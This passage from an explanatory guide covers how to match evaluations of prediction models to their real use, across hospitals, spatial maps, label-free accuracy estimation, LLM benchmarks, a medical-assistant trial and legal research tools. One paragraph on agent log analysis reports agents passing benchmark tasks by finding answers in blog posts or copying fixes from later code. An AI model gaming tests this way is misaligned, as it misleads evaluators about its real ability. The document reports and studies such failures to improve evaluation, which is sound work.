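For four of the five hospitals, the external score differed from the internal one in a way that would usually count against the model. When the researchers reweighted the external patients to resemble the development data, the gap shrank or disappeared for three of the four, which suggests that patient mix had caused much of it. The gap remained at the fourth, where fewer patients died than at the others (2.7% against 3.4%). Reweighting raised that rate only to 2.8%, so patients with the same recorded characteristics may have had different risks.

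At all five hospitals, predictions were markedly worse for patients unlike those in the development data. The hospitals that supplied that data could still use the model and withhold predictions for the occasional very unusual patient. An external hospital with many dissimilar patients would need to adapt the model, because those patients are part of its target population.

The Brier score exaggerates some of these differences. A model that predicts a group's death rate for everyone in it scores about 0.029 when 3% die and 0.056 when 6% die, so a high-risk group will usually score worse even if the predicted risks are right. This probably doesn't explain all of the differences, because the AUROC also differed between similar and dissimilar patients. The numbers of deaths were also small. At one hospital the error rose sharply in the most unusual tenth of patients, but with 2,005 patients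 and a death rate of 3.9%, a tenth contains about eight deaths on average. Hospital B could use the method to find out which patients to examine more closely, but would need more cases before it drew conclusions about a small group.

### The dispute over map accuracy

Ecologists who fill in maps from a limited number of sites have argued for years about whether to split their data randomly or hold out whole areas. Many report R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions explain. Ludwig, Moreno-Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models*, tested two kinds of global map both ways:

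| Map | R² with a random split | R² with a spatial split |
|---|---|---|
| Nematodes (tiny worms) in soil | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Specific leaf area (leaf area per gram of dry leaf) | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The maps appear to explain about half of the variation based on the first column, but closer to a quarter based on the second.

Critics of random splits object that nearby places tend to be alike (spatial autocorrelation). Field sites are often clustered, for example around research stations, so a random split puts most test sites close to a training site, although much of the map may be hundreds of kilometres from one. The critics therefore hold out whole blocks of land, or remove all training sites within a certain distance of each test site.

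Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object that this measures the wrong thing. A map has a fixed number of cells, and its true error is an average over all of them:

RMSE = √(average over all cells of (predicted value − true value)²)

A random sample of the map's cells gives an unbiased estimate of root mean squared error (RMSE), just as a random sample of voters gives an unbiased estimate of a party's support even if neighbours vote alike. On average, the proportion of cells close to training sites is the same in the sample as on the map. A spatial split tests only cells far from training sites, where predictions tend to be worse.

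They tested this argument on a map of forest biomass covering 928 by 1,642 km of the Amazon basin, which they treated as the truth. They drew 500 training samples of 500 cells under each of three sampling designs, trained a model on each sample, and compared the estimated error with the real error over the whole map. A separate random sample of test cells gave unbiased estimates under all three designs. Random splits gave nearly unbiased estimates when the training cells were spread over the whole area, but underestimated the error when the cells were clustered. Both kinds of spatial split overestimated the error under all three designs.

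Much of the pessimism comes from the distances between training and test cells. With 500 training cells placed at random in an area of that size, the average cell is only about 28 km from the nearest training cell. One of the spatial tests removed every training cell within 350 km of the test cell, so it measured performance at distances that almost never occurred on the map.

*Evaluation challenges for geospatial ML* (2023) points out that each side is right about a different use. Someone filling in gaps between evenly spread sites needs to know the error near those sites, while someone mapping a region without any sites needs to know the error far from them. Wadoux and colleagues prefer to test on a random sample from the mapped area. This works for both uses, but ISRIC, a soil research institute, acknowledges that it is often too expensive. In a global study, some of the random test sites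 would fall in remote deserts and rainforests.

### Matching the distances expected in use

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, propose choosing the split to suit the area where the map will be used. They call this prediction-domain adaptive evaluation. One version works like this:

1. For every location on the map, find the distance to the nearest training site.
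2. Make many possible splits, ranging from fully random to fully spatial.
3. For each split, find the distance from every test site to the nearest site used for training.
4. Choose the split whose distances in step 3 are most like those in step 1.

The method produces a nearly random split when the sites are spread evenly and holds out larger groups when they are clustered. The aim is to make the test as hard as the map's real use, not to make the test sites independent of the training sites.

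Linnenbrink and colleagues extended the Amazon experiment to four sampling designs: training sites spread randomly over the area, sites missing from some parts of the area, clustered sites, and sites all in one region, with the model predicting another. They repeated the experiment 100 times and compared the error estimates from random splits, spatial blocks and distance matching with the true error.

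Distance matching gave reliable estimates for the first three designs. In the fourth, where the model had to extrapolate fully, both distance matching and spatial blocks gave estimates that were too optimistic. Holding out part of the training region can place test locations far from the training data, but it can't reproduce the new region's climate or a different relation between climate and biomass. Similarly, no split of Hospital A's patients aged 40 to 79 can test a model on a patient aged 88. The estimates came closer to the true error when the researchers counted only locations inside the area of applicability. Only a random sample from the whole prediction area was guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate.

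The test can also differ from the map's use in ways other than geographic distance. In simulations with 200 sites, Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, found that distance matching removed the bias when sites were clustered, but not when they were concentrated at one end of an environmental gradient. They propose instead testing at a range of distances and weighting each result so that both the distances and the environmental conditions match those on the map. This nearly eliminated the bias in both cases.

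They also applied it to a map of nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, based on 503 monitoring stations in Germany. Half of the stations were in the most densely populated 2% of the country, where pollution is harder to predict. This time ordinary splits probably made the map look less accurate than it was, because they mostly tested it in cities. The weighted error estimates were typically 15 to 35% lower. Nobody knows the true error for Germany, so the evidence that the weighted estimates are better comes from the simulations. The weighted estimates were less precise, with an effective sample size of 63 stations, because a few rural stations had to represent most of the country.

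The lower figure is averaged over land area rather than population. A health agency that wanted to know how well the map predicts what Germans breathe should weight the results by population, which would make cities central to the test again. The choice of weighting depends on the claim being tested, so it can't be left to a method of splitting or weighting the data.

According to Nowosad, Bonannella and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating challenges in spatial machine learning*, it is still unclear when researchers should match distances on the ground and when they should match differences in the model's inputs. But the basic idea of matching the test to the deployment also applies to hospitals. Suppose the company has trained its model on patients from twenty hospitals. If the same hospitals will use it, a test on their later patients matches that use, and holding out whole hospitals would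 probably underestimate its performance. If Hospital B is a new customer, a random split would be too easy, because every test patient would come from a hospital in the training data.

### How many cases a subgroup needs

Hospital B also has to decide how many patients to test. Riley warns in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that many external validation studies are too small to give reliable answers. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group, but Riley recommends calculating the number needed for the specific model and setting.

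For accuracy, the calculation reverses the formula for the standard error (SE):

n = p(1 − p) / SE²

Here p is the expected accuracy. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1, or 5 percentage points either way, in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*. The standard error must therefore be at most 0.05/1.96, or about 0.0255. Nobody has measured the model's accuracy for patients aged 80 or over, so Hospital B should plan for the worst case, p = 0.5, which requires 0.25/0.0255², or about 385 patients in that age group. If the hospital could expect 85% accuracy, it would need 196.

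All 385 patients must be aged 80 or over. This age group makes up a fifth of the total, so a simple random sample would need about 1,925 patients to include that many. The hospital can save work by sampling each age band separately. The table compares two ways to choose 1,155 patients, assuming the model is 92%, 80% and 85% accurate in the three age bands.

| Sampling method | Patients aged 80 or over | Worst-case margin for that group | Margin for the whole hospital |
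|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 231 | 6.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 385 from each age band | 385 | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |

Taking equal samples from each age band improves the estimate for the oldest patients and barely affects the overall one. To calculate overall accuracy, the hospital must weight each band by its real share of patients. It should also choose its subgroups before seeing the results, because if it checks many, some will look unusual by chance.

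Other measures can need many more patients. Suppose 10% of patients aged 80 or over develop the illness within a year. To estimate the ratio of actual to predicted illnesses to within about 20%, the hospital would need about 900 patients in this age group. Estimating sensitivity takes even more, because it is calculated only from patients who become ill. To estimate it to within 5 points, whatever its true value, the hospital would need 385 ill patients, and therefore about 3,850 patients aged 80 or over. Even if the hospital could safely assume a sensitivity of 80%, it would need about 2,460. Only 2,000 of the 10,000 patients it sees each year are in this age group, so it would have to use several years of records, share the work with similar hospitals or accept a wider margin.

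## Estimating performance when deployment data have no labels

Hospital B won't know its current patients' outcomes for a year, but it already has their records, and the company has labelled cases from Hospital A. Several methods combine such data to estimate the model's accuracy at Hospital B. Because the outcomes are missing, each method relies on an assumption about how the two hospitals differ.

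### Importance weighting

Importance weighting counts a test patient more if similar patients are common at Hospital B, and less if they are rare there. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of inputs x at Hospitals A and B, and let e(x) be the model's error rate for patients with those inputs. Then

error at B = sum over x of q(x) × e(x) = sum over x of p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × e(x)

The last expression is an average over Hospital A's patients, with each patient weighted by q(x)/p(x). The company can estimate it by adding up the weights of the test patients the model got wrong and dividing by the total weight of all test patients.

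Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, state two conditions for this method. Patients with the same inputs must have the same risk at both hospitals, so that one e(x) applies to both. Every kind of patient at Hospital B must also occur at Hospital A, because otherwise p(x) is zero and the weight is undefined. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework for applying treatment effects to new populations, calls for checking this overlap before any weighting.

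Patients aged 80 or over don't meet the second condition, so the company can estimate accuracy only for the other 80% of Hospital B's patients. Patients aged 40 to 64 make up 37.5% (30/80) of that group.

| Age band | Share of test patients at A | Share of B's patients under 80 | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 64 | 80% | 37.5% | 0.469 | 92% |
| 65 to 79 | 20% | 62.5% | 3.125 | 80% |

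The estimate is 0.375 × 92% + 0.625 × 80% = 84.5%.

Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. Here 400 older patients supply 62.5% of the result. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about the same information:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 2,000² / (1,600 × 0.469² + 400 × 3.125²) ≈ 940

With 940 equally weighted patients, the 95% margin would be ±2.3 percentage points. The actual margin is ±2.5 points because the formula assumes that results vary equally in both age bands, but the model's results vary more among the older patients.

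### A range for the whole of Hospital B

Accuracy on the untested fifth of the patients could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. With 84.5% accuracy on the other four fifths, accuracy for the whole hospital is between 0.80 × 84.5% = 67.6% and 67.6% + 20% = 87.6%.

The best case is only 2 points below the 89.6% measured at Hospital A, but sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. Both figures come from the same test patients, so their sampling errors partly cancel, and the margin of error on the difference is about 1.4 points. Medical knowledge could narrow the range. If doctors are confident that the model performs no better for patients aged 80 or over than for those aged 65 to 79, the upper limit falls to 83.6%.

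The range depends on the model being as accurate in each tested band at Hospital B as it was at Hospital A. If Hospital B's blood analyser or billing codes lowered measured accuracy by 5 points in both bands, both limits would fall by 4 points. The patients within a band may also differ between the hospitals. Suppose the model is right about 85% of people aged 65 to 71 and 75% of those aged 72 to 79, and Hospital A tested equal numbers of each. If four fifths of Hospital B's patients in this band are aged 72 to 79, accuracy for the band is 77% instead of 80%, and the estimate for patients under 80 should be 82.6% instead of 84.5%.

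Narrower bands would fix this error, but each would contain fewer test patients. When there are hundreds of inputs, analysts usually estimate the weights with a classifier like the one in a two-sample test, as *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* describes. If the data include equal numbers of patients from each hospital, a patient with an 80% chance of coming from Hospital B gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4. A patient with a 99% chance gets a weight of 99, so a few unusual patients can dominate the result.

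The weights do not need to cover every difference between the hospitals. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) introduces the term "prediction error modifiers" for inputs associated with the size of a model's errors. Weighting by an input that differs between the hospitals but is unrelated to the errors reduces precision without removing bias. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) adds a second model that predicts the error from the inputs. The combined estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that with enough data it is correct if either the weights or the error model is correct. It still assumes that the hospitals' patient populations overlap and that the risks are unchanged.

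Weighting is easier to defend when the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population. *Personalized antibiograms for machine learning driven antibiotic selection* had no labels for some of the admissions on which its models would have been used. It estimated performance across all admissions, labelled and unlabelled, by weighting each labelled admission by the inverse of its estimated probability of having a label.

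### Using the model's own confidence

Many models give a probability for each possible answer, and the probability of the chosen answer is the model's confidence. If these probabilities were accurate at Hospital B, the model's average confidence there would equal its accuracy. But neural networks are often overconfident, and a correction fitted at one hospital may not work at another.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, uses confidence in a different way:

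1. Run the model on labelled cases from the original setting and record its confidence in each answer.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy on them.
3. Run the model on unlabelled cases from the new setting. The share above the same threshold is the estimated accuracy.

At Hospital A, the company would choose the threshold that 1,792 of the 2,000 patients exceed. The number of patients above the threshold has to equal the number the model gets right, but they need not be the same patients. If 79% of Hospital B's patients exceeded that threshold, the estimate would be 79%.

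Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence after applying a standard correction for overconfidence to both. The table gives the average error of each estimate, in percentage points of accuracy. In the last four rows, models learned broad categories from some of their subtypes, as a model might learn "dog" from a few breeds. The test images showed either those subtypes or new ones.

| Test images | Average confidence | ATC |
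|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same subtypes | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 11.4 |
| Objects, same subtypes | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 18.3 |

ATC was more accurate throughout, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions. The new subtypes are the closest equivalent here to patients aged 80 or over. Unlike importance weighting, ATC would give an estimate for those patients, but its estimates are least accurate in cases of this kind.

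### Using the agreement between models

A second approach builds on the finding that when many models' accuracies on new data are plotted against their accuracies on familiar data, the points often lie close to a line. Fitting that line normally requires labels from the new setting. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for these labels for neural networks by measuring agreement, the share of cases on which two models give the same answer. When the models' accuracies lay on a line, the agreements between pairs of models also did, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

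The simplest version of the method therefore fits the line to the agreements and uses it for accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve, which makes the points lie closer to a line. Suppose the agreements give a = 0.9 and b = −0.3. For a model with 89.6% accuracy, Φ⁻¹ is 1.26, the right-hand side is 0.83, and the estimated new accuracy is about 80%.

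A developer can also check whether the agreements lie on a line before relying on the estimate; if they do, R² is close to 1. The last two columns give the average error in percentage points using a refined version of the agreement method.

| Test images | R² of the agreement line | Agreement method | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
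| Tumour images from another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The low R² in the last two rows correctly predicted larger errors. For the wildlife cameras, even average confidence had a slightly smaller error, 4.5 points, than the agreement method. The agreement method also has a narrower scope than ATC. Baek and colleagues found that the two lines did not match for other kinds of model, such as random forests. The method also needs at least three models, although these can be copies saved at different stages of one training run.

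### Results from 2025 and 2026

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the largest independent comparison. It tested ten label-free methods on 1,444 image and text models and 29 shifted data sets. It used rank correlation to measure how well each method ranked the models, where 1 means the right order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Test data | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7, out of 10 |
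|---|---|---|---|
| Small images with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tumour images from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Chest X-rays, worst subgroup | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Earlier studies relied heavily on artificial corruptions, such as added noise, on which most estimation methods work. On the chest X-rays, a hospital that picked the model with the highest agreement-based estimate would probably have ended up with one of the worse models. The researchers suspect that overconfidence about certain subgroups causes such failures. In one collection of portraits, blond hair was strongly associated with women, so models labelled blond men as not blond and were most confident where they were wrong.

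Confidence can also mislead when some outcomes are rare, because models tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones, according to Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They fitted a separate correction for each class and tested it on 197 shifts, including skin images from seven outside collections. The average error of the accuracy estimates fell from 6.6 to 5.8 points across four methods, and from 4.4 to 3.5 for ATC. Sensitivity estimates remained much worse, with an average error of 15 points. When the test images contained only the two rarest classes, the corrected accuracy estimates were still off by 22 points.

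Two medical studies had more success in ranking models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models across hospitals, with a rank correlation of up to 0.943. At that value, one pair of neighbouring models is in the wrong order. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compared models that classify blood cells. In tests with equal numbers of each cell type, two agreement-based methods reached a correlation of 0.88 with true performance, against 0.27 for accuracy on the original data. A third method, based on how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the cell types, did just as well in those tests but failed consistently when the researchers changed the mix. They did not test the agreement-based methods on a changed mix.

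*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to rely less on the outputs of the model under test by adding a large external model as a reference. It reports better estimates than earlier methods on a range of data sets, but the external model can still make the same mistakes as the model under test.

### Why every method needs an assumption

The flu example shows why no improvement in technique can remove the problem. In October, 18 of 100 patients have both fever and a cough, and 9 of those have flu. Of the other 82, one has flu. A program that diagnoses flu whenever both symptoms are present is right about 9 + 81 patients, or 90%. In January, 42 of 100 patients have both symptoms, and nobody has tested them for flu. At least three explanations fit:

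| What changed | Patients with both symptoms who have flu | Program's accuracy in January |
|---|---|---|
| More people have flu (label shift) | 36 of 42 | 90% |
| More people have both symptoms, with unchanged odds of flu (covariate shift) | 21 of 42 | 78% |
| Another virus causes the same symptoms (concept shift) | 9 of 42 | 66% |

All three produce the same unlabelled data, so any method must give the same estimate in each case and be wrong in at least two. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that an arbitrary model's accuracy in the new setting can be determined only if the data and the assumptions together determine how inputs relate to outcomes there. This is the same obstacle as in the impossibility theorems for learning methods. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that more unlabelled cases describe the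 new inputs more precisely but cannot reveal which of the possible explanations is true.

Confidence and agreement depend only on the inputs and the models. If the inputs stay the same but their relation to the outcome changes, both methods will give the same accuracy estimate as before, however many predictions are now wrong. This may be common. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites a study in which changes in this relation were the main cause of performance losses across a wide range of real examples. Hospital B could reasonably use these methods to decide which model to test first, or as an early warning, but not as its evidence that the model is accurate enough.

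### Dividing a measured fall into its causes

Once Hospital B has some outcomes, it can find out why performance fell. Suppose it measures accuracies of 88%, 74% and 60% in the three age bands. Its overall accuracy is then 75.4%, 14.2 points below Hospital A's.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide such a fall into three parts. They first define a shared population that gives most weight to cases common in both settings:

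s(x) is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For the two hospitals, about 60% of the shared population is aged 40 to 64, about 40% is aged 65 to 79, and nobody is older. The method then changes one thing at a time:

| Step | Accuracy | Fall | What a large fall suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Hospital A's patients to the shared population, with A's results | 89.6% to 87.3% | 2.3 points | Reweight the existing training data and retrain |
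| From A's results to B's results, for the shared population | 87.3% to 82.5% | 4.8 points | Look for a missing input, or collect new labelled data at Hospital B |
| From the shared population to Hospital B's patients, with B's results | 82.5% to 75.4% | 7.1 points | Collect data on patients who were rare or absent at Hospital A |

The first and third parts come from a changed mix of patients, and the second comes from a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. In this example, reweighting alone would leave most of the problem in place.

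Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. One model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed a substantial part of the fall to a change in how the inputs relate to employment. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. When they added it and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The apparent change in the relation was therefore partly a difference in education between the two states.

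In two other tests, the mix of ages caused the fall in accuracy. A model trained only on people aged 25 or under was 66% accurate on the general population, and training on more people of all ages raised this to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. The researchers knew the causes in advance, so these tests show that the method can find the right answer in fairly simple cases.

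The same division explained why a popular remedy had failed on satellite images. The remedy trains a neural network to represent old and new images so similarly that a classifier cannot tell them apart. This reduced the loss from the changed mix but increased the loss from the changed relations, so the network did no better on the new images than an ordinary one.

A cruder approach is to test for a change in the mix of cases and attribute the rest of the fall in performance to changed relations between inputs and outcomes. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration in Credit Risk* (2026) does this for models that predict whether borrowers will repay. The part attributed to changed relations can then include the effects of unrecorded inputs. A large fall in a small group may also barely change the average. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) therefore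 searches for subgroups in which either cause has substantially reduced performance, after an expert has chosen the smallest subgroup and the smallest fall that matter.

### Worst-case estimates over subgroups

A company that plans to sell its model widely may know nothing about its customers' patient mixes. It can still estimate the model's performance on the worst-performing subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share α of the test population. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) show in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* that this worst-case error equals the average expected error over the share α of cases with the highest expected error.

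At Hospital A, the expected error is 20% for the older band and 8% for the younger one. The worst fifth of patients is the older band, so its accuracy is 80%. The worst half also includes younger-band patients who make up 30% of all patients, so its error is (0.2 × 20% + 0.3 × 8%) / 0.5 = 12.8%, and its accuracy is 87.2%.

For α = 32%, the worst-case accuracy is 84.5%, the same as the estimate for Hospital B's patients under 80. The two match because the largest weight in that estimate was 3.125, which is 1/0.32. A worst-case estimate for a share α covers every new mix in which no kind of patient is more than 1/α times as common as in the test, provided that risks stay the same. With α = 20%, the limit is five times as common. No value of α makes the estimate cover patients aged 80 or over, because the test included none.

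If the inputs included more than an age band, the company would need a second model to estimate the expected error for each kind of patient. Picking the patients with the worst results would not identify a recognisable group. The model was wrong about 10.4% of the test patients, so the worst tenth chosen that way would have an accuracy of 0%. The method therefore fits the error model on one part of the test data, averages the error of the patients with the highest expected error in another part, and corrects for mistakes in the error model.

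The company can also set an acceptable accuracy and find the smallest subgroup size for which the model meets it. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this a certificate of robustness. If the company requires 85% accuracy, the smallest size for age at Hospital A is about 34% of the tested patients. Every mix of the two age bands at least that large meets the requirement, and some smaller ones do not.

On real data, the worst case can be much worse than the average. The researchers compared four models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, using 4,788 patients. For the worst 5% of patients, the squared error was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well as the more complicated ones even on these patients, which is a good reason to prefer it.

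Worst-case estimates can also distinguish models that perform similarly on average. Four models for classifying satellite images had accuracies of 59% to 61% on images from before 2013. The worst-case estimates, which used only those images, favoured one called CLIP WiSE-FT, although another had the best average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT scored 56%, while the others scored 51% to 53%. In Africa, where all four did worst, it scored 38% and the others 31% to 33%.

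The result depends on which characteristics may define a subgroup. If any combination of hundreds of inputs counts, the worst subgroup may be a mix of patients that no hospital would ever see, and the estimate will be too pessimistic. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) lets users choose which variables may change and which must stay fixed, and suggests putting the worst subgroup on a "warning label". Small subgroups also require a large test set, because the worst 5% of 2,000 patients is only 100 people.

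Hospital B knows its age mix, so the range of 67.6% to 87.6% is more useful to it than a worst-case estimate over other mixes. A worst-case estimate would help more if the hospital expected its mix to change, for example because a neighbouring clinic was about to close, or if it wanted to make sure that a good average did not hide poor results for a sizeable group of patients.

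## Matching tests to use for language models and agents

The methods described so far treat each case as a row in a table. Every patient has an age, a blood count and a type of admission, so the company can say which ages it tested and Hospital B can count its patients outside that range. A language model accepts any text, and often images and files, so its inputs have no fixed columns to compare. Two people who want the same thing may type requests that share hardly any words.

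Users also affect the result. A risk model reads the patient's record directly, but a chatbot has only what the user types, and the user then decides what to do with the reply. A test that gives the model a complete question and grades its answer leaves out both steps.

The software around a model also affects its performance. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Developers call the software that supplies the tools and instructions a scaffold. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, with 94 tasks from seven companies that use agents in their main business. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64 out of 100 in one scaffold, Claude Code, and 53 in another, Codex. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular scaffold, and changing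 either one produces an untested system. Scores also varied by field, from 62 in technology research to 30 in human resources.

An agent can also pass or fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from step-by-step records of agents' work. Some agents passed by finding the answers in blog posts or by copying a fix from a later version of the code. Others failed because of a missing tool or an overly strict grader. Even a solution that passes legitimately may not be good enough to use. On SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed.

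### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published a guide to the statistics of such tests called NIST AI 800-3. As NIST's *New Report* explains, a single accuracy figure can stand for two different quantities. If pᵢ is the probability that a model answers question i correctly, then

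benchmark accuracy = average of pᵢ over the questions in the benchmark

generalized accuracy = average of pᵢ over all questions similar to those in the benchmark.

The estimates are often nearly the same, but their margins of error differ. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. A model always answers 140 correctly and answers the other 60 correctly half the time, so its benchmark accuracy is 85%. The table gives the 95% margins of error in percentage points.

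| Runs of each question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Repeating the same questions averages out the model's inconsistency, so the margin for benchmark accuracy shrinks towards zero. The margin for generalized accuracy stays above 3 points because 200 other questions might have been easier or harder. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer who wants to say that one model is better at a subject, and not just at one list of questions, needs to use the wider margin.

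NIST also recommends a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty together with each language model's ability. In a simple version,

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question.

This gives narrower margins of error for generalized accuracy if its extra assumptions hold. It can also reveal differences that an average hides. NIST tested 22 language models, and a set of them averaged about 83% on each of two groups of logic and reasoning questions. On questions about small tables of data, the models answered any given question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether arguments were valid, they were more likely to answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so asking again would expose more of their errors.

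On a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A user therefore cannot safely assume that a model will answer a question correctly just because an expert would find it easy.

Generalized accuracy covers only questions like those in the benchmark. Accuracy in use also depends on how users phrase their questions and what they do with the answers, so estimating it requires evidence about people as well as models.

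### What happened when people used the models

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured this gap in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

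When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a model chose the right action about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

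*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial's data to divide the fall into steps.

| Who provides the information and the answer | Cases with a relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| The model answers from the doctors' full description | 95% |
| The model answers from one message in a participant's words | 83% |
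| The model answers after a conversation with a participant | 64% |
| The participant answers after the conversation | 34% |

The size of each fall depends on the order in which the researchers changed the conditions, so the split between the first two is approximate. About half of the total fall came from the conversations, and a benchmark with realistic wording and several turns could measure that part. The rest came from people's decisions, which no test of the model alone can measure. Reynolds's audit of linked claims checks for this kind of break.

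The transcripts help explain both parts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of them, and in 16 the first message left out important information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and received opposite advice: one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models also suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and users were poor at choosing among them.

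The scoring may explain part of the last drop. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. This would not explain the results for choosing a course of action, where each answer was a single choice.

Neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well real people would do with the models. On 236 exam questions about the same conditions, a model could score above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. When a language model played the patient in place of the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients' scores for each scenario had no relation to the real participants' scores, so subtracting a fixed amount would not have corrected the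 simulation.

The trial took place in 2024 with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old models, and the participants only imagined being ill. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. We can't infer how well people would do with newer models from this trial, or from higher scores on medical exams.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

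Sellers can also extend a claim beyond the tested range by leaving its main term undefined. Language models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Legal publishers have tried to prevent these by having the software search a database for relevant documents and give them to the model with the question. Some then advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations or said their tools avoided hallucinations, without publishing tests to support the claims.

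In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three of these tools on 202 questions, which they registered in advance so that they could not choose them after seeing the answers. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly said that a source supported a statement.

| Tool | Hallucinated | Incomplete or refused | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
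|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% | 18% | about 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | over 17% | 62% | nearly half |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% | 25% | about 44% |

The last column matters because a tool can lower its overall hallucination rate by answering fewer questions. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database.

If "hallucination-free citations" means only that every cited case exists, the sellers' claim could be true and a lawyer could still receive bad advice, because a real case may not support the sentence that cites it. In one answer, Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid and cited a real case in which the court had struck the law down.

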